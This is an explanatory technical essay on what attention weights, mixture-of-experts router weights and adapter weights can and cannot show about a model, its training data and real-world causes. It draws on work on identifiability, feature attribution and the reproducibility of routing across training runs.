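# When learned routing and attention weights support claims about the data and its causes

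## What a gate weight is and what people infer from it

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions that use parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. In many networks, part of this arithmetic produces gate weights, which set how much each of several inputs or components contributes to the next step. A translation system may compute one gate weight for every word of the source sentence each time it writes a word of the translation. A large language model may compute one for each of a hundred or more sub-networks and then run only the few with the largest weights.

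People tend to interpret gate weights because many of them lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and because they attach to things that have names, such as a word, a task or a gene. Researchers have read them as evidence of which word mattered to a classification, which subject a sub-network covers, which tasks resemble each other and which gene regulates which. Some of these readings are only about the network. Others are about the text or measurements used in training, or the real-world process behind those measurements (the phenomenon), and these need evidence beyond the weights themselves.

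### Three kinds of gate

Attention weights are the most familiar kind. They occur in transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token at each layer by a vector known as its hidden state. Attention moves information between positions. For position $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ that it can draw on, a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. With $d$ as the length of the key vectors, the score, the attention weight and the output are

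$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$'s content receives in the output for position $i$. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, so a model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each layer has 1,024 attention weights for a single pair of words.

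Router weights occur in mixture-of-experts models. Such a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token, which saves computation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the standard version as follows. The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's hidden state $h$ to give one score per expert, and the layer keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

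$$g = P h, \qquad s_e = \mathrm{softmax}(g)_e, \qquad \mathrm{output} = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h).$$

Here $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is the computation that expert $e$ performs. Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and then normalise the results.

Adapter mixtures combine small additions to a finished model. An adapter is a small set of parameters that engineers train for one task while the original model stays frozen. In the common low-rank form (LoRA), adapter $m$ adds the product of two thin matrices, $B_m A_m$, to a frozen matrix $W$. A mixture of $M$ adapters computes

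$$h' = W h + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m B_m A_m h .$$

The weights $w_m$ may stay fixed for a whole task, or a small router may compute them for each input. Some methods require the weights to sum to 1, while others allow any values, including negative ones.

In the three cases, the gate weight multiplies a value vector, an expert's output or an adapter's update, respectively. How far the result moves depends on both the weight and what it multiplies.

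### One router decision in numbers

In this example, a layer has four experts and uses two of them per token. The token is "stent" in a sentence about heart surgery, and its hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two keep the arithmetic simple.

| Expert | Its row in the router | Score | Softmax share | Share after rescaling the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
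| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (1.0, −1.0) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 | not used |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.0) | −1.0 | 0.03 | not used |

Expert 1's score is 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 = 2.0, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The formula above multiplies the outputs of experts 1 and 2 by 0.61 and 0.22. Many models first rescale the two shares to sum to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

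Suppose expert 1 returns the vector (0.1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2). After weighting, expert 1 changes the hidden state by a vector of length 0.07 and expert 2 by one of length 0.54. Expert 1 has almost three quarters of the gate weight but moves the hidden state about a seventh as far as expert 2.

The scores depend only on the token's hidden state. Any token whose hidden state lies close to (2, 1) will go to the same two experts, whatever its subject. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that similar hidden states must receive similar scores, and show that dissimilar hidden states can receive similar scores too. This happens because a difference between two hidden states that is at right angles to every row of the router leaves every score unchanged. With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a hundred experts, there are many such differences.

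### Four claims about one medical expert

In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) identified 23 "medical" experts, including expert 121, in layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that takes both images and text. Their method needs no medical data. It passes each expert's router row through the matrix that the model uses to turn hidden states into words, takes the ten highest-scoring words, and has the model judge whether each one relates to medicine. An expert counts as medical if at least nine do. When they ran six datasets of images and questions through the model, it used the medical experts more on the medical datasets than on the others.

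Someone who has seen these results might call expert 121 "the medical expert" because it receives most of the medical tokens. That phrase could express at least four claims.

A *computation claim* states that a component received a certain weight on a certain input, for example that the router gave expert 121 a weight of 0.4 on this patch of this X-ray. A log of the run is enough to verify it. Counts of such facts are equally reliable, but they involve a choice of denominator that is easy to miss. In a corpus of 10,000 tokens, 500 of them medical, an expert might receive 4,000 tokens, including 400 of the medical ones. It would then receive 80% of the medical tokens, but only 10% of its tokens would be medical. *RouterInterp* (2026) accounts for this by dividing a subject's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus. This expert would score 10% over 5%, or 2, which is a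 much weaker lean towards medicine than "80%" suggests. Not all published work makes this adjustment. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an expert that handles 78% of code tokens and 65% of mathematical ones, and presents this as sharp specialisation, but these figures don't show what share of the expert's tokens are code.

A *model claim* goes further and states what the model's output depends on or what a component does, such as that the model relies on expert 121 to answer medical questions. The log cannot establish this because a large weight can go with a small contribution, as the arithmetic above showed. The natural evidence is an intervention in which a researcher disables the expert and checks whether medical answers get worse, both by more than other answers do and by more than they would after disabling another expert that is used as often.

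In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain which claims each kind of evidence supports, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in a layer merely correlates with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes the refusal rate, the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attacks. Claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt are harder still to support, and they regard these as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For expert 121, a successful disabling experiment would support the claim that removing it harms the model's answers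 on these medical tests, but it would still be a guess that medical knowledge is stored there.

There is some evidence that the tokens an expert receives do not always show what it does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in typeset formulas, on tokens from any subject. A single name for an expert may also cover several functions, since *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the neurons that matter inside an expert change with the subject more than routing can explain.

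A *data claim* is a claim that the weights reflect a statistical regularity in the data. For expert 121, the regularity might be that medical images share features that distinguish them from satellite pictures and geometry diagrams. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that the grouping comes from the data and not from the training recipe, which often includes a load-balancing rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. The evidence is much stronger if the grouping reappears in a fresh training run and researchers also find it with a method that doesn't use this model. The researcher also has to specify the regularity, because medical tokens differ from others in vocabulary, source, layout and grammar as well as in subject. Marsili and colleagues found that hidden states of text tokens cluster more by part of speech than by domain, while those of image patches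 cluster more by dataset than by colour or position.

Finally, a *causal claim* is that the weights reflect what causes what in the phenomenon. Suppose expert 121 receives tokens about diabetes and tokens about kidney failure, and a reader infers that one disease leads to the other. The conclusion is true, but the routing is poor evidence for it, because the same pattern could arise for two diseases that merely share textbook chapters or both occur in elderly patients. To support a causal claim, a researcher needs an intervention in the world, such as a clinical trial, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. Disabling the expert is an intervention on the model, so it shows only what causes the model's output.

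The four claims need not be established in order. For example, a router may separate medical tokens very reliably because they are distinctive, while the expert that receives them returns a vector close to zero. The data claim would then be true even though the model claim is false.

### Parts of a model and the model as a whole

Philosophers and statisticians have examined the general form of inferences from a model's components to the world, without reference to gates. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that individual parts of a machine-learning model generally do not represent parts of the phenomenon, although the model as a whole can represent some aspects of it.

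Freiesleben and colleagues start from the way scientists read traditional models. In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, the variables stand for the two bodies, the equation for the attraction between them, and the parameters for their masses and the strength of gravity. They call such a model *elementwise representational*, meaning that every variable, relation and parameter represents something in the phenomenon, with exceptions such as noise terms. Modellers achieve this by choosing a few variables based on theory, restricting the relations between them, and removing any element they cannot interpret. A scientist can then inspect one element and draw a conclusion about the corresponding part of the world.

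They illustrate this with school grades. A dataset from Portugal records students' grades in Portuguese and mathematics on a scale from 0 to 20, along with 30 other variables such as age and parents' education. A linear model predicts the mathematics grade $Y$ from the Portuguese grade $X_p$:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_p + \epsilon .$$

The fitted value of $\beta_1$ is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. This means that a student whose Portuguese grade is one point higher has, on average, a mathematics grade 0.77 points higher. A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has an expected mathematics grade of 10.46. These interpretations are only as reliable as the model, which predicts poorly. Its mean squared error on held-out students is 16.0, so its predictions are typically off by about four grade points.

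A three-layer neural network that uses all the variables reduces the error to 8.9, or about three grade points. A linear model with all the variables reaches 12.4, so the extra inputs explain only part of the gain. The network has three 31-by-31 weight matrices and three vectors of offsets, and no entry in them corresponds to the single coefficient of 0.77. Any one weight may raise, lower or not affect the predicted grade, depending on all the others. Nobody designed the weights to have individual meanings, and some common techniques work against it. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend on any one of them.

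What the network as a whole represents depends on the training objective. If a model minimises squared error, the best possible model $m$ is the conditional mean, $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. Minimising absolute error gives the conditional median, and minimising cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, gives the full conditional probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$. These quantities are properties of the data distribution and do not depend on the architecture. A well-trained network approximates them, so we can use it to approximately answer questions that we could answer with the ideal predictor.

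Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a procedure of four steps. The researcher begins with a question about the phenomenon and writes it as a statistical quantity, for instance the expected mathematics grade given the Portuguese grade, $E[Y \mid X_p]$. The next step is to show that this quantity follows from the ideal predictor. It does, by averaging over the other variables $X_{-p}$ as they actually occur among students with that Portuguese grade:

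$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_p\,\big] = E_{X_{-p} \mid X_p}\big[\,m(X) \,\big|\, X_p\,\big].$$

They call this kind of calculation a *property descriptor*. The researcher then applies it to the trained network and real data, and estimates the uncertainty, including the part that arises because the network only approximates $m$.

Two descriptors can be computed for the grades without interpreting any weights. The first is a curve that rises only between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few students and the confidence bands are wide. The second measures how much worse the network predicts when the Portuguese grade is scrambled in a way that preserves its relation to the other variables. The drop in accuracy is distinguishable from zero at the 90% level, so the Portuguese grade carries information about mathematics that the other variables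 lack.

A language model that minimises cross-entropy on the next token is drawn towards the true probabilities of that token given the context, which gives its predictions a theoretical link to the data. The objective does not specify which expert should handle a medical token, and two models could predict equally well while dividing the work among their experts quite differently. A claim about medical text that rests on the gate weight of expert 121 therefore needs a separate argument connecting that weight to the data.

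The procedure requires a question stated in terms of the model's inputs, which is a serious limit in the settings where people interpret gates. Such a question is easy to state when the inputs are grades and absences. With images or sound, as Freiesleben and colleagues concede, someone must first translate "tumour" or "word" into pixels or frequencies, and such translations are notoriously hard to find. This difficulty probably explains some of the appeal of interpreting experts, since a named expert seems to provide the translation already.

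### Why the method yields associations and not causes

A property descriptor can only describe associations. It uses the predictor and knowledge of how the variables are distributed, both of which come from observed data. If two causal explanations would produce the same data, they lead to the same predictor and the same distribution, so the method cannot tell them apart however large the dataset.

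Reading well may help students understand mathematics problems, or diligent students may do well in both subjects without either skill affecting the other. Either explanation could produce a coefficient of 0.77 and the same curve from the network. But if a school offered tutoring in Portuguese, mathematics grades would rise under the first explanation and not under the second. Freiesleben and colleagues place their method on the lowest rung of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation, below questions about interventions and questions about what would have happened to a particular student. A researcher can answer those questions only with extra information, such as experimental data or the assumption that the dataset includes every relevant common cause.

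They also caution that many papers on causality in interpretable machine learning study causal effects on a model's predictions. For example, changing an applicant's recorded age may change the predicted credit risk, but this does not show how ageing affects repayment.

### The case that some parts do represent something

Some people think that parts of a network have meaning. On this view, human concepts are close to the best available tools for prediction, so a network trained to predict will rediscover them. The network would combine pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into objects, and a unit deep in the network would come to represent something like a dog, even though nobody designed it to.

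Freiesleben and colleagues find this unlikely. They accept that researchers have found units associated with human concepts, but the associations tend to be weak, and a single unit tends to respond to several concepts. One well-known unit in an image network responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Changing such units also generally doesn't affect predictions the way changing the concept should. Most of the supporting research concerns images, where people can spot nested concepts comparatively easily.

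Marsili and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence from routers for the contrary view. Besides examining the medical experts, they compared all 19,900 pairs of 200 object classes and found that classes with related meanings tend to use the same experts, even when they look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. Retraining only the experts that their method had identified for mathematics, medicine or remote sensing matched or surpassed retraining the whole model, while updating between 21.7% and 47.0% of its parameters. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all of these results.

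But it supports a weaker conclusion than the contrary view needs. The correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts is −0.38, which leaves roughly 86% of the variation in overlap unexplained. The structure is clearest for images, which is consistent with the reservation of Freiesleben and colleagues. Most importantly, an expert represents medicine the way a mass in Newton's model represents a mass only if its weight tracks medicine and little else, and changing the weight has the same effects as changing the subject. A preference for medical images is not enough to meet either condition.

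Part of this dispute is about how to interpret hidden states. Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation comes from how the hidden states are arranged, not from the routing mechanism, because a router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state. If they are right, the claim "this expert stands for medicine" can be no more secure than "this direction in the hidden state stands for medicine", and researchers have been arguing over claims about directions since long before mixture-of-experts models became common.

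### Link uncertainty

In the philosophy of science, Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is *link uncertainty* rather than the network's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon.

She introduces the idea with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. The coins end up segregated. This explains how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences. Whether it explains segregation in any actual city depends on evidence that such preferences drive people's moves there. Knowing every step of the algorithm doesn't provide that evidence, and researchers gathered some only years later.

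Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the model can add to understanding (within limits, since its training images showed mostly white skin).
- The "deep patient" model learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical conditions. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which ought to be easy. Its makers suspected that routine screening was to blame, because a test that nearly everyone has does not discriminate between patients. Sullivan concludes that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and so only partly tracks disease.
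- One sorts photographs from dating websites by sexual orientation, with a reported accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both orientation and the face. But the network also used grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other research speaks against the theory.

The three models are equally opaque but differ widely in how much understanding they provide, so something other than opacity must explain the difference. The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that someone who wants to know *why* a particular patient is at risk may need to understand the model's inner workings as well as the outside evidence.

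Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects instead that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain. She argues that the models are empirically grounded descriptions of dependencies in data, and that understanding is blocked by ignorance of the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies, which she calls *mechanism uncertainty*. In the terms used for expert 121, Jensen places the difficulty between the data claim and the causal claim. Sullivan's notion is broader, which is useful in the deep patient case, because the dependency the model found in hospital records was real but partly a dependency on doctors' habits. A "medical" expert could similarly respond to the layout of clinical notes or the grey backgrounds of scans.

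### True to the model or true to the data

A researcher who knows which claim is at issue can still choose a method suited to a different one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for Shapley values, a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among the input features. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes with each, and averages the changes over all possible orders. The difficulty is deciding what to assume about the features not yet added.

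There are two ways to define $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of known features. The *observational* version uses correlations in the data to infer the unknown features from the known ones: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The *interventional* version sets the known features by hand and breaks their links to the rest: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

Chen and colleagues use a small model to show the difference between interventional and observational credits. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction to explain is 6, for the input (1, 1, 1). The interventional credits are 1, 2 and 3, and the observational credits are the same if the features are independent. Suppose instead that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8. If $x_2$ is learned first, it also gives information about $x_3$, so its credit is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. If it is learned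 after $x_3$, its credit is only 5 − (3 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The average is 2.4, and by the same reasoning $x_3$ receives 2.6. Although the model is the same, the correlation has shifted observational credit from $x_3$ to $x_2$, which has the smaller coefficient.

With real data, the observational version can even credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. The interventional method gave it no credit, but the observational method gave it some because it correlates with features that were inputs.

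Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model. Using a model of loan defaults, they moved hypothetical applicants' top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional values. A biologist cares instead about the process behind the data. To imitate that case, Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. A sparse linear model (Lasso) tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, so the observational values, which spread credit across each group, recovered more of the 40 true genes.

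That result is limited as evidence about causes because the simulation was built so that genes drive the response and nothing else influences both the genes and the response. In a real laboratory, spreading credit produces a better list of candidates to test, but experiments are still needed to establish the causes.

Chen and colleagues also say that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this as a value judgement that takes the model out of its context of use, which is unhelpful for assessing its effects on real populations. The objection has some force, because a lender's model that never uses ethnicity may still depend on it through correlated features, and the observational version can reveal this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes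 the choice between the two versions as controversial.

A raw gate weight comes with neither guarantee. It belongs to one model, yet it does not measure how much the output depends on the component it multiplies. As a guide to the data, it has the same weakness as the sparse model in the gene experiment. If two experts could handle medical tokens equally well, a router that keeps only the highest scores may send nearly all the tokens to one, and the other will look unrelated to medicine. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in the gene data by changing the model instead of the explanation, so which genes appeared to matter depended on a choice made before training. They used an elastic net, which shares coefficients among correlated genes, and it recovered more of the true ones even with interventional values.

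## Checking that the weights are determined and reproducible

A router may favour one of two equally capable experts by chance, in which case the preference is an accident of one training run. Before interpreting a gate weight, a researcher should therefore check whether it could just as well have had another value.

Statisticians call a quantity in a model *identifiable* if the model's input-output behaviour determines its value, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. In the model $y = abx$, $a$ and $b$ are not identifiable. If the data fix the product $ab$ at 6, then $a = 2$, $b = 3$ fits exactly as well as $a = 1$, $b = 6$, and more data won't distinguish them. Adapter mixtures have the same ambiguity, since doubling $B_m$ and halving $w_m$ leaves the output unchanged.

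Gate weights can fail to be determined or reproducible in several ways. Different attention weights might have given the same output on one input. A router with different parameters might compute the same function on every input. A second training run might reach a different function that predicts equally well.

### Shifts and renumbering

A softmax depends only on the differences between its scores. In the example of the token "stent", the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 gave expert 1 a share of 0.61. Scores of 6.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0 give the same shares, so the same two experts rank highest. Adding one vector to every row of the router's matrix can cause this shift. With the hidden state (2, 1), adding (3, −2) to each row raises every score by 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. The size of the increase depends on the hidden state, but it is always the same for all four experts.

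A single row of a softmax router therefore has no meaning of its own, because only the differences between rows affect the output. This matters for Marsili and colleagues' method of finding medical experts, which converts each router row into words. Adding a common vector to every row could change those words without changing the model's behaviour at all. The experts they found did receive more of the medical data, so the common part was probably small, but subtracting the average row first would remove the doubt. (A router that uses sigmoids doesn't have this freedom, because a sigmoid treats each score separately.)

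Swapping two experts' parameters along with their router rows also leaves the layer's function unchanged. A layer of 16 experts can be numbered in about 21 trillion equivalent ways. A label such as "Expert 121" therefore identifies an expert only within one trained model, and the expert with that number in another training run has no special connection to it.

### Attention weights that the output does not fix

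Suppose an attention head draws on three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give an output of 2. So do (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0). A softmax never returns exactly 0, but it can come arbitrarily close. Someone would conclude from the first set of weights that the head averages all three tokens, and from the third that it uses only the middle one.

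The three sets differ by multiples of the vector (1, −2, 1). Its entries sum to 0, so adding it keeps the total weight at 1. Adding it also leaves the output unchanged, because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0. The directions in which the weights can move without changing the output form the *null space*.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that real attention heads have such directions whenever the input is long enough. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, keeping the output fixed imposes $d_v$ conditions on the $n$ weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. Because every softmax weight is strictly positive, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive, so infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output. In BERT, the language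 model they studied, $d_v$ is 64, so a 66-token input has at least one free direction and a 512-token input has at least 447. The weights can change less when one token already holds nearly all the weight, because the others can hardly fall any further.

The network still computed one set of weights, so a computation claim about them is unaffected. The model claim that the output depended on token 2 having a weight of 1/3 is doubtful, because the output could have been the same with a weight of almost 0 or almost 1.

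Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They project the weight vector $\alpha$ onto the null space and subtract the result, which leaves what they call *effective attention*:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{null}}(\alpha).$$

On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective and raw attention in BERT were identical below 64 tokens and became less correlated as the passages grew longer. Published work had found that raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks on the marker that separates two passages, but this peak disappears in effective attention. This agrees with an earlier analysis by Clark and colleagues, which used a quite different method, based on gradients, and suggested that attending to the marker has very little effect.

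Effective attention is a poor guide to which token a head drew on. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, all three sets of weights reduce to (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which produces 2 but sums to only 6/7. If the head instead puts weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on the tokens, the output is 1.03 and the effective attention is about (0.07, 0.15, 0.22). The token that supplied 98% of the mixture now has the smallest effective attention, because the projection selects the shortest vector that gives the same output, and that vector need not resemble the head's actual weights. Effective attention can still show that an output did not require a large weight on some token.

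### Which alternatives should count

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof by Brunner and colleagues covers only the second half of the computation, in which the weights multiply the values, and omits the first half, in which the head produces the weights from queries and keys. For a review of 100 tokens, the scores form a 100-by-100 table, but if the query and key vectors have length 64, at most 64 of its rows can be linearly independent. The head could never compute an alternative set of weights that needs more independent rows of scores than this, whatever its parameters.

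To see how much this limit matters, they trained a small classifier on film reviews and selected reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative weight tables that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative needed a score table with more independent rows than the head could supply.

This weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it, because Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random. Tables that meet the limit are so rare among random ones that a sample would almost certainly miss them even if there were infinitely many. When they left out the softmax and used the raw scores as weights, they could construct alternatives that meet the limit. They conclude only that attention is more identifiable than previously thought. They also suggest designs that reduce the problem, such as shorter key vectors or longer value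 vectors. These designs did not reduce accuracy on ten text-classification datasets, although the models had a single layer and the tasks were fairly easy.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) tries to repair effective attention instead. Its version, *efficient attention*, subtracts only directions whose entries sum to 0, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. All three sets of weights in the example then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is easier to read. The paper also claims to prove that efficient attention never contains negative weights and is therefore always a set of shares, but this is false. The weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which sum to 1 and give the right output of 1.03 but include a negative share. Replacing raw weights with efficient ones barely changed the predictions on four text-classification datasets, as expected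 when both give the same output. Like effective attention, though, the method picks the shortest candidate only by convention.

### What the whole function determines

Additional inputs can distinguish between sets of weights that give the same output on one input. If the third value in the example changed from 3 to 6 and the weights stayed the same, the output would rise by 1 under equal weights and would not change under (0, 1, 0). In a real network the weights would change too, so only a proof can show that additional inputs remove the ambiguity.

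*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) considers stacks of single-head attention layers in which every token attends to every other. It shows that, except in special cases, the complete input-output function of such a stack determines how each layer scores pairs of tokens, and hence its attention weights on every input. The query and key matrices remain ambiguous because only their product affects the scores, but this ambiguity doesn't change the attention weights.

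One of the exceptions is a layer that makes all token vectors identical. The layers after it then average identical vectors, so no set of inputs can reveal how they weight them. Konda also shows that identification can be extremely fragile in practice. Learning anything about the scores of a one-layer stack from the function's derivatives at zero input requires derivatives up to order 3. For the last layer of stacks with two, three and four layers, the required orders are 7, 19 and 55. The theorem also does not cover the multiple heads per layer, feed-forward blocks and skip connections found in ordinary transformers.

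Having several heads makes a real difference, as one can see from the synthetic task in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), which different combinations of attention patterns fit equally well. A version with plain numbers shows how. Suppose the correct output is $4x_1 + 2x_2$. One solution has a head that looks only at position 1 and multiplies by 4, and another that looks only at position 2 and multiplies by 2. But the following is also true:

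$$4x_1 + 2x_2 = 10\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2\right) - 4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}x_2\right).$$

In this second solution, both heads blend the two positions. The two solutions give the same output for every possible input, so a perfectly trained model could learn either, and its attention weights would not show which one generated the data.

### Identifiability theorems for mixtures of experts

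Mixtures of experts have stronger guarantees, at least in the form that statisticians study. Their model predicts a measured outcome $y$ from an input $x$. Each expert $j$ contributes a bell curve with centre $E(x, \beta_j)$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and a softmax gate weights the curves:

$$f(y \mid x) = \sum_j \frac{\exp(a_j + b_j \cdot x)}{\sum_l \exp(a_l + b_l \cdot x)}\; \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid E(x, \beta_j), \sigma_j^2\big).$$

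*Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2023) covers softmax-gated models whose experts are linear in $x$, and *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers more general experts. Both state that if two such models assign the same probabilities to outcomes for almost every input, they have the same number of experts and the same experts. The models can differ only through the ambiguities of the softmax router, which are the arbitrary numbering of the experts and a shift in the gates common to all experts.

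The theorem compares two models of the same form. To use it as evidence about the world, one also has to assume that the data came from such a mixture. Large language models meet few of the conditions:

| Condition | Large language models |
|---|---|
| The data come from a mixture of this form (a correctly specified model) | Fail. Nobody believes that a router and a few hundred experts generated human text. |
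| All experts differ from one another | Doubtful. Nothing in training rules out near-duplicates. |
| An expert's behaviour fixes its parameters (identifiable experts) | Fail. Renumbering the neurons inside an expert leaves its output unchanged. |
| The differences between the experts' gating vectors $b_j$ are all distinct | Probably hold, since exact coincidences are unlikely after training. |
| The researcher observes $x$ and $y$ directly | Fail. Earlier layers learn the router's input, and later layers transform the experts' output. |
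| Every expert contributes to every prediction | Fail. The router uses only the top few. |

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to language models. It treats each expert as a function, ignoring its internal parameters, and assumes nothing about where the data came from. One of its theorems covers routers that pick two or more experts. Again, only shifts and renumberings preserve the layer's function. But this result requires a stricter condition on the experts, which must differ from each other somewhere in every region of the input space, however small. Networks built from ReLU units often violate this condition, because two of them can coincide over a whole region. The theorem also determines an expert's behaviour only on the inputs that the router sends to it.

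Even where the theorems apply, learning the right gate can take a very large amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues show that if a model has exactly as many experts as the process that generated the data, its errors shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ data points, so halving them takes four times the data. If two of the model's experts fit the same true expert, the error in their gating vectors shrinks only as $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times the data. With three experts fitting the same one, it takes 4,096 times the data. The true number of experts has no clear meaning for a language model, so the $n^{-1/2}$ rate is unlikely to apply.

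All these results concern models that compute the same function, but two training runs almost never produce the same function, and several functions may be equally good. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a series of 62 experiments with small language models, concludes that the structure of the routing does not determine how well these models predict text. If so, a low loss is not evidence that the router's way of dividing the tokens is the only right one.

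### Eighty training runs

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, measured how small a change is enough to alter a training run's routing. Engineers train large models on many machines, and the way they split the work (the layout) often changes between runs. A new layout should make no difference mathematically, but it changes the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the result of every addition, a different order can change the final digit.

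Xin trained 80 small language models on educational web text. The basic version had 25 million parameters and six layers, each with 16 experts, of which the router picked four per token. Nine runs used different layouts but the same starting weights, data and settings. Other runs changed the seed, the order of the data, the number of processor threads, or a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Xin then ran each model and the reference model on the same 16,384 unseen tokens. The table gives the results at 32-bit precision. The middle column shows how much the predicted probabilities differed, as a multiple of the difference caused by a new seed.

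| Change from the reference run | Difference in predictions | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| New layout (8 runs) | 0.80 | 92% |
| One weight nudged (3 runs) | 0.81 | 93% |
| Different number of threads (1 run) | 0.79 | 92% |
| Different order of data (3 runs) | 1.46 | 96% |
| Dense model, new layout (2 runs) | 0.12 | no router |

The quality of the models did not change. The final loss ranged from 4.576 to 4.610 across the nine layouts, and from 4.582 to 4.626 across four runs with new seeds. The loss alone would not have shown that the layout runs had produced different models.

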